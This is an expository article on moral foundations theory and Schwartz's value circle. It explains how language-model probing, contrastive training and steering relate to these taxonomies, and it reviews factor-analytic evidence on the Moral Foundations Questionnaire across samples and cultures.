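# Value theories built into training objectives, and whether the learned geometry confirms them

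## Moral foundations, the value circle and how a model can represent them

Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, traces human moral judgement to a small number of innate concerns, such as care for the vulnerable and loyalty to one's group. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values sorts people's guiding goals into ten values arranged in a circle. Each theory contains a taxonomy, which is a list of categories and any relations its proponents claim between them.

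Researchers who work on language models have borrowed both taxonomies. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) divides the work on moral foundations into training models on text labeled with the foundations and examining which foundations show up in existing models' answers. Some researchers also report that the geometry of the numbers inside a model, meaning the distances and angles between them, matches a theory. Such a match might reflect something about human morality, or it might follow from the labels and the training, whatever human morality is like. Psychologists have long had a similar argument about whether answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire show the five foundations it was designed to measure.

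### Moral foundations theory

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004, in opposition to a tradition that treated morality as one thing. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern study of moral development, took it to be justice, and Carol Gilligan added care. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, drawing on research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, argued that people also moralize duty, respect and purity. Haidt and Joseph searched Shweder's work, other catalogues of moral concerns and the evolutionary literature for concerns that recur across cultures and already had an evolutionary explanation. They compared moralities to cuisines, which differ enormously but all have to please the same few taste receptors. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) lists the five foundations that came out of this search.

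| Foundation | Ancestral problem | What sets it off today | Typical emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors |
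| Authority | Forging good relationships within hierarchies | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear |
| Sanctity | Avoiding infectious disease | Immigration, sexual behaviour that people regard as deviant | Disgust |

Sanctity is also called purity, and before 2012 the theory's developers called loyalty "ingroup", so older work can seem to use a different list of foundations.

Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean organized in advance of experience, which is a weaker claim than saying morality is fixed. They compare the mind to a book, with genes writing the first draft and upbringing revising it. On this view, a Hindu girl who grows up bowing to her elders and a girl from a secular American home start with the same readiness to learn about rank but end up with very different adult moralities. One adult's morality can't show which parts were innate, so the evidence has to come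 from many cultures, from infants and from other primates. No study of a language model can test innateness, because the model learns from text by people whose upbringing had already shaped their morality. Concerns that every society had invented for itself would leave the same traces in that text as concerns that evolution had prepared.

Whether the foundations are distinct from one another is a separate question. *Moral Foundations Theory* sets out five criteria for a foundation: people condemn third parties over it, they react to violations quickly and emotionally, it is widespread across cultures, there is evidence of innate preparedness, and an evolutionary model explains its advantage. The evidence in 2013 was uneven. Nobody had yet shown the authority foundation in infants, and sanctity lacked evidence from both infants and other primates.

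A candidate that meets all five criteria must also differ from the foundations already on the list. In 2013, Graham and colleagues rejected equality because fairness already covered it. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used new questionnaire data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution), and counted both as foundations. It is also unclear whether loyalty and authority are separate foundations. Ravi Iyer, a co-author of the 2013 chapter, suggested that both might belong to a single concern with putting the group's interests before one's own.

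Liberty, the usual sixth foundation, was proposed to fill a gap in the original five. Iyer and colleagues compared 11,994 self-described libertarians with liberals and conservatives, and found that the libertarians endorsed all five foundations rather weakly but scored higher than both other groups on questions about economic and personal freedom. Graham and colleagues listed liberty as a candidate foundation, along with efficiency, ownership and honesty. "The six foundations" can therefore mean either the original five plus liberty or the 2023 list, which replaces fairness with equality and proportionality and does not include liberty.

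The original five also fall into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives score higher on the binding ones. Atari and colleagues note that several studies have replicated this. The grouping is the main relation the theory predicts between its categories, but it is loose. Graham and colleagues point out that sanctity can concern what people do alone with their own bodies, and that fairness can serve the group when it targets free-riders.

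Zangari and colleagues describe moral foundations theory as well established, but its developers are more cautious. Graham and colleagues expected their particular list of foundations to change within several years, and Atari and colleagues concede that the five-factor model has fitted questionnaire answers poorly by conventional standards.

### Schwartz's value circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He intends his list to include all the core values that cultures around the world recognize. The ten values form a circle, in this order: universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself), conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which is next to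 universalism. Conformity and tradition share a wedge because, as Schwartz (2022) explains, they have the same broad goal.

The closer two values lie on the circle, the more similar the motives behind them and the less those motives conflict. Achievement and power are neighbours because personal success and social position tend to strengthen each other. Achievement and benevolence lie on opposite sides because pursuing one's own success is likely to get in the way of helping others. Two axes summarize the circle. One sets self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). The other sets openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement.

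A circle is a much more exact prediction than a split into two groups. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle connect it to the circumplex, a pattern of correlations that Guttman described in 1954. Any value's correlations with the others fall as one moves round the circle, reach their lowest point on the far side and then rise again. Schwartz derives a further prediction about attitudes and behaviour. If voting for a left-wing party is linked most strongly with universalism and least with security, its links with the values between them should weaken step by step from universalism to security, in either direction round the circle.

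If conformity and tradition count as one wedge, the circle has nine wedges, which can be arranged in 20,160 different orders, not counting rotations and mirror images. The theory specifies one of these orders. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations.

Moral foundations theory is not wholly independent of Schwartz's theory, because Haidt and Joseph consulted Schwartz's earlier work with Wolfgang Bilsky when they compiled their foundations. Any agreement between the two taxonomies is therefore weaker evidence for them than if they had been developed separately.

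### Two rival accounts

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) holds that all moral judgement revolves around perceived harm, defined as an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. On this account, conservatives moralize chastity because they, unlike liberals, see harm in violating it. Schein and Gray accept that people care about loyalty and purity but deny that each has a separate mental mechanism behind it. They compare the foundations to musical genres, which merely name varieties of music. Graham and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this view, arguing that one process cannot explain why incidental disgust makes moral judgements harsher, or why people think differently about care and sanctity violations. Schein and Gray point out that participants do see harm in the acts that researchers had designed to be harmless. More recently, *Liberals and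 Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues) reported twelve studies on people's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable. These assumptions explained the link between ideology and moral judgement, usually better than moral foundations did.

*Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) starts from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do, and treats morality as a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. It identifies seven types of cooperation and predicts a moral domain for each: family, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. Group loyalty, deference and fairness have counterparts among the moral foundations. The foundations of care and purity correspond to no specific type of cooperation, and the paper predicts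 that neither will form a coherent domain. *Is it good to cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse) tested a separate prediction in 60 societies, that people everywhere regard the seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good. People could do so without distinguishing the seven kinds from one another.

All of these accounts can describe the same sentence, such as one about a soldier who deserts under fire. The desertion is betrayal in moral foundations theory and betrayal or cowardice in Curry and colleagues' scheme. Schein and Gray would look for the comrades it harms.

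### How a model represents text

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. The list has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, a widely used language model, and 1,024 in the larger version. These numbers give the text a position in space, just as two coordinates give a position on a map, and texts that the model treats alike tend to lie near each other.

The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings seen as arrows from the origin. For arrows a and b it equals

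(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. Suppose a model used only two numbers per text. It represents a sentence about comforting a child as (3, 1), one about splitting a bill evenly as (2, 2) and one about defiling a shrine as (−1, 3). For the child and the bill, the products sum to 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, the lengths multiply to about 8.94, and the cosine is 0.89: the arrows point in nearly the same direction. For the child and the shrine the products sum to zero, so the cosine is 0 and the arrows stand at a right angle. Length makes no difference; (6, 2) would give the same results as (3, 1).

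A cosine of −1 means that two arrows point in opposite directions, not that they have opposite meanings. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, so models that learn from context often place them close together. Achievement and benevolence could likewise conflict as motives without pointing in opposite directions in a model. In a space of 768 dimensions, two directions picked at random are usually almost at right angles, with a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a near-right angle between the directions for care and sanctity would be unremarkable by itself.

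A classifier is a rule, learned from labelled examples, for assigning labels to new texts. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a text's embedding by a weight, adds the results and assigns a label such as "care" if the total passes a threshold. High accuracy on new texts shows that the embeddings contain some information related to the label, but that information may be superficial. If most of the loyalty examples mention armies or sports teams, a classifier can do well by detecting those topics.

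Contrastive training changes a model's embeddings. The researcher chooses pairs of texts that belong together and pairs that do not, and training moves the texts in the first kind of pair closer together and those in the second kind further apart. If the researcher pairs texts by moral foundation, the training objective rewards the model for clustering them by foundation. A researcher can also build the order of the value circle into the objective by rewarding small distances between neighbouring values and large distances between opposite ones.

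A probe direction, by contrast, comes from a model that the researcher does not modify. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), for example, takes sentences that illustrate one of six foundations (the older five plus liberty) and matching neutral sentences, and runs them through a model with 16 layers, or successive stages of processing. At each layer, it averages the model's internal activity over each sentence, which gives 2,048 numbers per sentence, and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the foundation's sentences from the neutral ones. The classifier's weights, rescaled to length 1, are the probe direction for that foundation at that layer. Six foundations and 16 layers yield 96 directions per model.

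The meaning of such a direction depends on the comparison texts. These probes separate each foundation from neutral text, not from the other foundations, so all six directions may share a component for moral content in general. If that component made up half of each direction's squared length and the remainders were orthogonal, every pair of foundations would have a cosine of 0.5. A researcher could mistake that for a special similarity between particular foundations, even though all pairs would be equally similar.

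Steering changes a model's internal activity along a direction while the model writes. The researcher replaces the activity h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. If adding the care direction makes the model's advice gentler, the direction affects behaviour. A probe cannot establish this, because a classifier may pick up information that the model never uses. Like probing, steering does not show which taxonomy of values is right, because researchers can also steer a model towards traits that nobody considers moral foundations, such as cheerfulness or gloom.

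### Three claims and the test of support

Papers on value theories and language models often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a classifier can predict a theory's labels from text. Accuracy well above chance on new sentences, preferably from a different source, is enough to show this.

A stronger claim is that the theory's categories are the right way to divide the moral domain. Schein and Gray could accept that foundation labels are predictable and still reject this claim, just as software can sort songs by genre although genres are only names. Supporting the claim requires evidence that these categories do better than alternatives, such as the seven categories of Curry and colleagues.

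The remaining claim is that the categories lie where the theory places them relative to one another, with care near fairness, for example, or achievement next to power and opposite benevolence.

A model can learn a theory's categories and the relations between them even if the theory is wrong, as astrology illustrates. A classifier could learn to tell descriptions of Aries from descriptions of Libra, because astrologers write them to differ. Its embeddings might also reflect an opposition between the two signs, because astrologers base their descriptions on a zodiac that places them opposite each other. Neither result would show that people come in twelve kinds. Sentences that researchers write to illustrate a moral foundation have the same weakness as evidence. Posts or speeches that people wrote for their own purposes have less of it, although annotators still label them using the theory's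 definitions.

The same finding can also support one claim and weaken another. Suppose the directions for loyalty and authority turn out to be almost parallel. This would support the predicted relations, because two binding foundations are expected to be close. It would equally support Iyer's suggestion that the two are a single foundation, and to that extent it would count against the division into five.

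One test applies to all three claims: a result supports a claim only so far as the result would have been less likely had the claim been false. In terms of probability,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false).

If a geometry with five neat clusters has a 95% chance of appearing whether the division into five is right or wrong, the ratio of the two chances is 1, and seeing the clusters should not change anyone's mind. If the chance drops to 19% when the division is wrong, the ratio is 5, and a person who began at even odds should move to odds of five to one that the division is right, or a probability of about 83%.

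Researchers seldom know the probability in the denominator, but they can estimate it roughly by experiment. A scrambled control repeats the analysis with the theory's labels or ordering shuffled at random. If the match is just as strong, the theory's content did not produce it. A rival taxonomy control repeats the analysis with a different set of categories that a model can also learn from the text. Shuffling alone cannot show whether the categories are the right ones. True labels will beat shuffled ones whenever the sentences under each label share some vocabulary, so the horoscopes would pass a scrambled control.

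Shared vocabulary also weakens the evidence from an exact match to the value circle, because it makes some of the 20,160 possible orders more likely than others even if Schwartz's theory is false. Schwartz describes power and achievement as both concerned with social esteem, and conformity and tradition as both subordinating the self to outside expectations. Texts about these neighbours will often use similar words, so a model can place them side by side without any information about which motives conflict when people act.

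The extreme case is a guaranteed result, which the objective or the analysis would produce whether or not the theory is true. If contrastive training pulls sentences into five clusters by label, the clusters are evidence that the training worked, but they are little evidence for the theory. A lack of clusters would be equally weak evidence against it, since the most likely cause would be a fault in the training or labels too inconsistent to learn.

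## What questionnaire surveys show about the five foundations

Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) has two parts. In the first, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One of these relevance items is "Whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty". In the second part, people rate their agreement with statements, called judgement items, also from 0 to 5. One is "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn".

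Two of the 32 questions only catch people who aren't paying attention, for instance by asking whether it matters morally that someone was good at math. The other 30 include three relevance items and three judgement items for each foundation. Adding up the six answers for a foundation gives a score from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity.

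This scoring assumes the five foundations exist, since six answers can be added up into a purity score whether or not they have anything in common. If the purity items do measure one thing, people who rate one of them highly should also tend to rate the others highly, more than they do items about loyalty or care. Even then, people may be responding to repeated words rather than an underlying moral concern. One purity item asks whether someone "did something disgusting", and another states that people should not do disgusting things. Respect for authority likewise appears in both parts of the questionnaire.

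### Factor analysis

A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers assume explains why answers to several questions vary together across people. In the standard model, a person's answer to item i is

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢf + εᵢ,

where f is the person's level on the factor. The loading λᵢ is the amount by which the answer rises when f rises by one unit. The intercept τᵢ is the expected answer when f is zero, and the error εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer, including carelessness.

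Nobody observes f, so researchers test the equation through its consequences for covariances, which measure how far pairs of answers rise and fall together. Suppose that every item and factor has a variance of 1 and that the errors are independent. Two items on the same factor then have a covariance of λᵢλⱼ. Two items on different factors have a covariance of λᵢφλⱼ, where φ is the correlation between the factors. For all items at once, the implied covariances are

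Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ,

where Λ contains the loadings, Φ the correlations between factors and Θ the error variances.

If two care items have loadings of 0.6 and 0.5, their covariance should be 0.30. If a loyalty item has a loading of 0.7 and the care and loyalty factors correlate at 0.2, its covariance should be 0.084 with the first care item and 0.070 with the second. With these loadings, the first care item must covary 1.2 times as strongly as the second with each of the other 28 items, a pattern that real answers can easily violate.

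Researchers use the model in two ways. In exploratory factor analysis, every item may load on every factor. The researcher chooses how many factors to extract, then rotates the axes to make the loadings easier to interpret. All rotations reproduce the covariances equally well, so researchers cannot tell from the answers alone which axes are right. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor and usually fixes all other loadings at zero.

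The confirmatory model is very restrictive for the full questionnaire. The 30 items have 30 variances and 435 covariances, or 465 observed quantities. The model with five correlated factors fixes each factor's variance at 1 to set the scale and has 70 adjustable parameters: 30 loadings, 30 error variances and 10 correlations between factors. This leaves 465 − 70 = 395 degrees of freedom, which are independent ways the answers can fail to fit the model. An exploratory analysis with five factors has 100 more adjustable parameters and so only 295 degrees of freedom.

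A researcher can build the five foundations into an analysis of questionnaire data and still find that they fit poorly, because the analysis, unlike contrastive training, does not change the data.

The method can detect a difference between two foundations only if some people care more about one and others care more about the other. Arm length and leg length, for example, vary together so closely across people that a factor analysis of body measurements might combine them into one factor for size. Similarly, if two foundations merge in a survey, people may still have separate psychological mechanisms for them, but the survey would give no evidence of this.

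### How closely a model fits

Most researchers start with χ², which measures the gap between the observed covariances and those the model implies. If the model is exactly right, χ² should equal the degrees of freedom on average. In a large sample, even a trivial error in the model pushes χ² far above that, so researchers usually rely on two indices that adjust the excess.

The root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA, spreads the excess over the degrees of freedom and the sample size N:

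RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))].

Lower is better. The comparative fit index, or CFI, compares the excess with that of a null model in which no two items are correlated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀),

where the zeros mark the null model's values. A CFI of 1 is the best possible. If χ² is below the degrees of freedom, both formulas count the excess as zero. Many researchers follow the advice that Hu and Bentler published in 1999, which asks for a CFI above about 0.95 and an RMSEA below about 0.06. Others accept a CFI of 0.90 and an RMSEA of up to 0.08.

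In *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, for example, Harper and Rhodes (2021) fitted a model with 18 items and three factors to the answers of 322 British adults and obtained a χ² of 335 with 132 degrees of freedom. The χ² exceeds the degrees of freedom by 203, so the RMSEA is √[203 / (132 × 321)], or about 0.07. Their CFI was 0.87, so the null model's excess must have been about 1,560. By the looser standards, the model passes on RMSEA and fails on CFI.

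Studies of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire often run into this conflict, and the two formulas together explain why:

CFI = 1 − (df / df₀) × (RMSEA / RMSEA₀)².

If a five-factor model of 30 items has an RMSEA of 0.06, its CFI is about 0.95 when the null model's RMSEA is 0.25, but only about 0.85 when the null model's RMSEA is 0.15. The null model assumes that the items are uncorrelated, so its RMSEA is low when their correlations are weak.

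The methodologist David Kenny suggests disregarding the CFI when the null model's RMSEA is below 0.158. This is a reasonable defence of the questionnaire against the criticism that its CFI falls short of 0.95. The defence is awkward, though, because it depends on the items being only weakly correlated, which leaves the five factors with less to explain.

### Five factors or fewer

The main evidence for five factors comes from Graham and colleagues' 2011 validation study. The participants were volunteers who had found the website YourMorals.org and wanted feedback on their own morals; 80% lived in the United States and 87% were White. The lecture slides *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory* quote the study's conclusion that the five-factor model fitted better than its competitors, "weighing both fit and parsimony", and fitted well in 11 areas of the world. The first half of that conclusion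 is about relative fit, and the best model tested can still describe the answers badly.

Studies using the full questionnaire have found mixed support for five factors. Davies, Sibley and Liu (2014) tested 3,994 people in New Zealand and found that a five-factor model fitted reasonably well. A model in which the five factors depend on two broader ones, individualizing and binding, fitted about equally well. In Turkey, Yilmaz and colleagues found that five factors fitted better than the alternatives but somewhat below the usual standards. Zakharin and Bates (2021) found in *Remapping the foundations of morality* that no previously proposed model fitted adequately in a mainly British sample of 2,271 people.

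Moreira, Souza and Guerra, in *Validity Evidence of a Brazilian Version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, used exploratory and confirmatory analysis, starting with an online sample of 341 adults. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, cite support for five factors in Brazil, New Zealand, Sweden, Turkey and three ethnic groups in China. They also cite studies that did not find five factors, including one of young adults in Pakistan.

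Harper and Rhodes gave the questionnaire and nine questions about liberty to 428 British adults, recruited mainly through Facebook, Twitter and political forums on Reddit. To decide how many factors to extract, they ran a parallel analysis, which compares the strength of each dimension in the real answers with its strength in simulated data. The analysis indicated five factors, but they kept three because they judged the fourth and fifth to be weak and thought a simpler measure would be more coherent. They called the three traditionalism (mostly items from the binding foundations), compassion (items about care and fairness) and liberty.

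The five indicated factors were not the five foundations, so dropping two of them is less unfair to moral foundations theory than it looks. Authority and purity items loaded together on the first factor. Two loyalty items, about betraying one's group and showing a lack of loyalty, formed most of the fourth. Care and fairness items split by question type, with relevance items from both foundations loading on the second factor and judgement items from both on the fifth. This looks like a method factor, meaning shared variation that comes from how researchers word or ask the questions. Using far larger samples, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring Morality* that modelling the two question types greatly improves fit.

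Harper and Rhodes then compared models in their second sample, the 322 adults of the worked example.

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Their three factors, after removing items that fitted badly | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Their three factors, before removing those items | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Five foundations | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Individualizing and binding, as two higher-level factors | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Five foundations plus liberty | 0.66 | 0.08 |

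The comparison unfairly favors the first row, because Harper and Rhodes removed the items after seeing how they performed in this sample and then tested the shortened model on the same people. Any model should fit better after that. The five-foundation model and the model with two broader factors both fit poorly, and their CFIs differ by only 0.01.

The correlations between people's foundation scores are more informative. Scores contain error, which makes the correlation between two scores lower than the correlation between whatever they measure. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. The usual estimate of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when a scale has more items and when those items correlate more strongly. In Harper and Rhodes's second sample, the alphas were 0.66 for care, 0.61 for fairness,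 0.74 for loyalty, 0.79 for authority and 0.71 for purity. The correction has these effects:

| Pair of foundations | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Care and fairness | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Authority and purity | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Loyalty and purity | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Care and purity | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Care and authority | 0.19 | 0.26 |
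| Care and loyalty | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Fairness and purity | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Fairness and authority | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Fairness and loyalty | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The corrected values are rough because alpha is an imperfect estimate of reliability, but every pair within a group is at 0.87 or more and every pair across the groups is at 0.39 or less. This strongly supports the split between individualizing and binding foundations, at least among British adults who answer political surveys online. It gives very little support to the finer division into five. The value for loyalty and authority is about what one would expect if the two were a single concern, like the ethic of community that De Buck and Pauwels take from Shweder's work.

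But the choice of examples may have exaggerated these correlations. The loyalty items mention love of country and pride in its history, and one authority item asks about obeying a commanding officer. A conservative could score highly on both sets because the examples appeal to conservative tastes. Harper and Rhodes cite an experiment by Voelkel and Brandt (2019) in which liberals strongly endorsed loyalty when asked about a labour union instead of a country. With more varied groups and leaders, loyalty and authority might separate more clearly. The two-group split might also weaken, since part of it may reflect the political slant of the examples.

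### The 20-item form

Many international surveys use a shorter version of the questionnaire, with two relevance and two judgement items per foundation. Haidt writes on the website of *The Righteous Mind* that this 20-item version is the shortest he and his colleagues are willing to endorse. The five-factor model has fit data from this version especially poorly.

De Buck and Pauwels gave a Dutch translation of the short form to 1,496 students at a university in Ghent, in Belgium. The same students completed the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which asks how much money they would want for violating each foundation, for example by kicking a dog in the head. Its top answer is that they would not do it for any amount. The models fitted the two questionnaires very differently:

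| Model | CFI / RMSEA, 20-item questionnaire | CFI / RMSEA, Sacredness Scale |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.52 / 0.105 | 0.90 / 0.07 |
| Two factors: individualizing, binding | 0.65 / 0.090 | 0.93 / 0.06 |
| Three factors: care with fairness, loyalty with authority, sanctity | 0.72 / 0.081 | 0.93 / 0.06 |
| Five factors | No solution | 0.94 / 0.06 |

The calculation for the five-factor model of the short questionnaire did not converge. De Buck and Pauwels attribute this to a very high correlation between the fairness and purity factors. The alphas were also low, from 0.41 for fairness to 0.53 for authority. An alpha of 0.41 on four items means that the fairness items correlated with each other at only about 0.15 on average.

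When scales have low reliability, correcting their correlation for measurement error can produce an estimate above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. With alphas of 0.41 for fairness and 0.50 for purity, the correction divides the observed correlation by about 0.45, so an observed correlation of 0.46 would become 1.02. Two more items of the same quality for each foundation would raise the divisor to about 0.55 and make an impossible estimate less likely. Graham and colleagues accepted low alphas on purpose, because they preferred varied items that cover a whole foundation to near-duplicates that correlate strongly. That is a sound choice for a score, but it makes the factors harder to tell apart.

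The foundations also grouped differently among the Ghent students than among the British adults. In the three-factor model, sanctity correlated at 0.69 with the factor combining care and fairness and at 0.72 with the factor combining loyalty and authority, while those two factors correlated at only 0.18 with each other. Sanctity was therefore about as closely related to the individualizing foundations as to the other binding ones. This counts against the theory's two-group split, but not strongly, because the model fits so poorly.

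A five-factor model fit the Sacredness Scale best, with a CFI just under 0.95, which De Buck and Pauwels call acceptable. But a single-factor model reached 0.90, and the factors in the three-factor model all correlated with one another at between 0.71 and 0.84. De Buck and Pauwels suggest that the shocking content of the questions may be responsible. A student who refuses to do anything repulsive for money will give the top answer to every question, whatever the student's foundations are. Much of the five-factor model's good fit therefore comes from something that all 20 questions share.

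Iurino and Saucier (2020) ran the most demanding international test of the short form. They used data from about 8,000 students in 27 countries, including Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Peru and Ukraine, with 139 to 411 students per country. They divided the countries into three sets of nine so they could revise a model in one set and check it in the next. In all nine countries of the first set, the original five-factor model produced at least one between-factor correlation above 1.

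They then pooled the answers from those nine countries and rotated the factors to match the loadings Graham and colleagues found in 2011 as closely as possible. Even so, only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the intended factor. One factor consisted of a care item about emotional suffering and a fairness item about treating people differently. Another was mainly love of country.

A revised model, in which some items could load on more than one factor, gave usable results in six of the nine countries in the second set. The comparative fit index (CFI) ranged from 0.79 in Spain to 0.95 in Morocco. In the third set, the revised model gave usable results in only two of nine countries. Iurino and Saucier concluded that five factors were too many for the data.

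They also listed reasons not to blame the theory alone. The country samples were small, the students received money instead of feedback about their morals, and the fixed order of the questions may have inflated correlations between neighbouring items. But other researchers had analysed the Social Axioms Survey, a questionnaire about general beliefs, in the same samples and found impossible estimates in only two countries, so the samples were good enough for at least one other questionnaire. An international team had developed that survey together from the start. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire began in the United States, and its developers have since revised it.

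### Comparing groups

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, also used the short form, in 30 societies. They found that five factors fitted well, and better than two, in both WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD societies. This seems to contradict Iurino and Saucier, who first fitted the model country by country. Doğruyol and colleagues instead compared two large groups of societies. Combining countries gives samples large enough for stable estimates, but it can also hide countries where the model fails. Atari and colleagues have also questioned whether dividing societies into WEIRD and non-WEIRD makes sense.

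The two studies also use "stable" and its opposite for different degrees of measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers test for it by making more and more of the model equal across groups and checking how much the fit worsens. The table's right-hand column gives Iurino and Saucier's results for the revised model in the six countries of the second set where it worked (1,906 people in total).

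| Level | What must be equal across groups | What it allows researchers to compare | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factor | The general structure | 0.87 |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | Relations between factors and other variables | 0.82 |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the factors | 0.62 |
| Full, or strict | Also the error variances | Averages of raw scores, with equal precision | 0.49 |

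Doğruyol and colleagues found configural invariance but not metric invariance. The same items belonged to the same five factors in both kinds of culture, but the strength of the links between items and factors differed. If that is right, it supports the claim that the five categories are widespread, but it doesn't justify saying that one culture values purity more than another.

Scalar invariance matters for such comparisons because groups that care equally about a foundation can still rate an item differently. One purity item is whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. If a religious group and a secular group cared equally about purity, but the religious group rated this item 1.5 points higher out of habit, its total purity score would be 1.5 points higher on the scale from 0 to 30.

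Davis and colleagues found a similar problem within the United States in 2016. The five-factor model fitted poorly in a sample with a larger share of Black participants than earlier studies had. They also tested each foundation separately among Black and White college students and found metric but not scalar invariance. Metric invariance here means that items were related to their foundation about equally strongly in both groups, so researchers could compare how a foundation relates to, say, religiosity in each group. Without scalar invariance, however, a difference in the groups' average scores might come from the items instead of the foundation. The poor fit bears on the division into five foundations, but the lack of scalar invariance does not, because categories can be real even if a questionnaire measures their levels with a bias.

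A lack of invariance may not invalidate the best-known comparison of averages, between liberals and conservatives. Harper and Rhodes cite work by Brandt, He and Bender (2020) suggesting that it does not change the conclusions about ideological differences.

Researchers also disagree about whether the questionnaire has metric invariance between men and women, meaning that its items load equally on the factors for both. In New Zealand, Davies and colleagues found that the full questionnaire does. De Buck and Pauwels rejected metric invariance for the short form in Ghent, using their three-factor model. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of test. De Buck and Pauwels relied on a significance test, which can detect small differences in a sample of 1,496 students. Another common rule rejects invariance only if the CFI drops by more than 0.01. The Ghent data would have passed that rule,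 because the CFI rose from 0.70 to 0.72 when De Buck and Pauwels made the loadings equal. Neither test's result means much for the short form, though, because the three-factor model already fitted poorly among both men and women.

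## Why the five-factor model fits badly, and the models offered instead

A five-factor model can fit badly because the moral domain does not divide into those five parts, or because people's answers depend on things other than their morals, such as the wording of a question. Only the first problem would require changing the theory.

### Two types of question

The questionnaire asks half its questions about relevance and half about agreement. Some people call almost every consideration relevant, and some agree with almost every statement. To allow for such habits, researchers give each question type its own method factor m and add it to the standard equation:

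xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢf + μᵢm + εᵢ,

where μᵢ is the item's loading on the method factor. Suppose that every item loads at 0.5 on its foundation and 0.4 on its method factor, that the foundations correlate with one another at 0.2, and that the method factors are independent of everything else. Pairs of items then have these covariances:

| Pair of items | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Same foundation, same question type | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 |
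| Same foundation, different type | 0.25 |
| Different foundations, same type | 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21 |
| Different foundations, different types | 0.05 |

A researcher looking for only two dimensions in such answers would find the two question types, even though the answers also contain five foundations. Each type covers 15 items and each foundation only six, so the types would dominate whenever their loadings exceeded about 0.28.

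Akhtar, Francis and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in Pakistan. For *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society*, they gave the questionnaire to 370 people aged 18 to 26 who had always lived in Punjab. The two main dimensions in the answers matched the two question types, relevance and judgement, and each contained items from all five foundations. The researchers made a 12-item scale from each. Both scales were highly reliable, with alphas of 0.89 and 0.88, but they correlated with each other at only 0.29.

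Akhtar and colleagues had expected the two question types to behave differently, because they considered the judgement items more personal and thought Muslim beliefs might make people reluctant to deny having good qualities. In line with this, the judgement scale correlated at 0.23 with how close people felt to their religion, and the relevance scale at only 0.03. However, the result does not show that the five foundations are absent in Punjab. Akhtar and colleagues call their analysis confirmatory, but they used principal components, an exploratory technique that picks out the strongest dimensions first, and they did not test whether foundations remained after accounting for question type.

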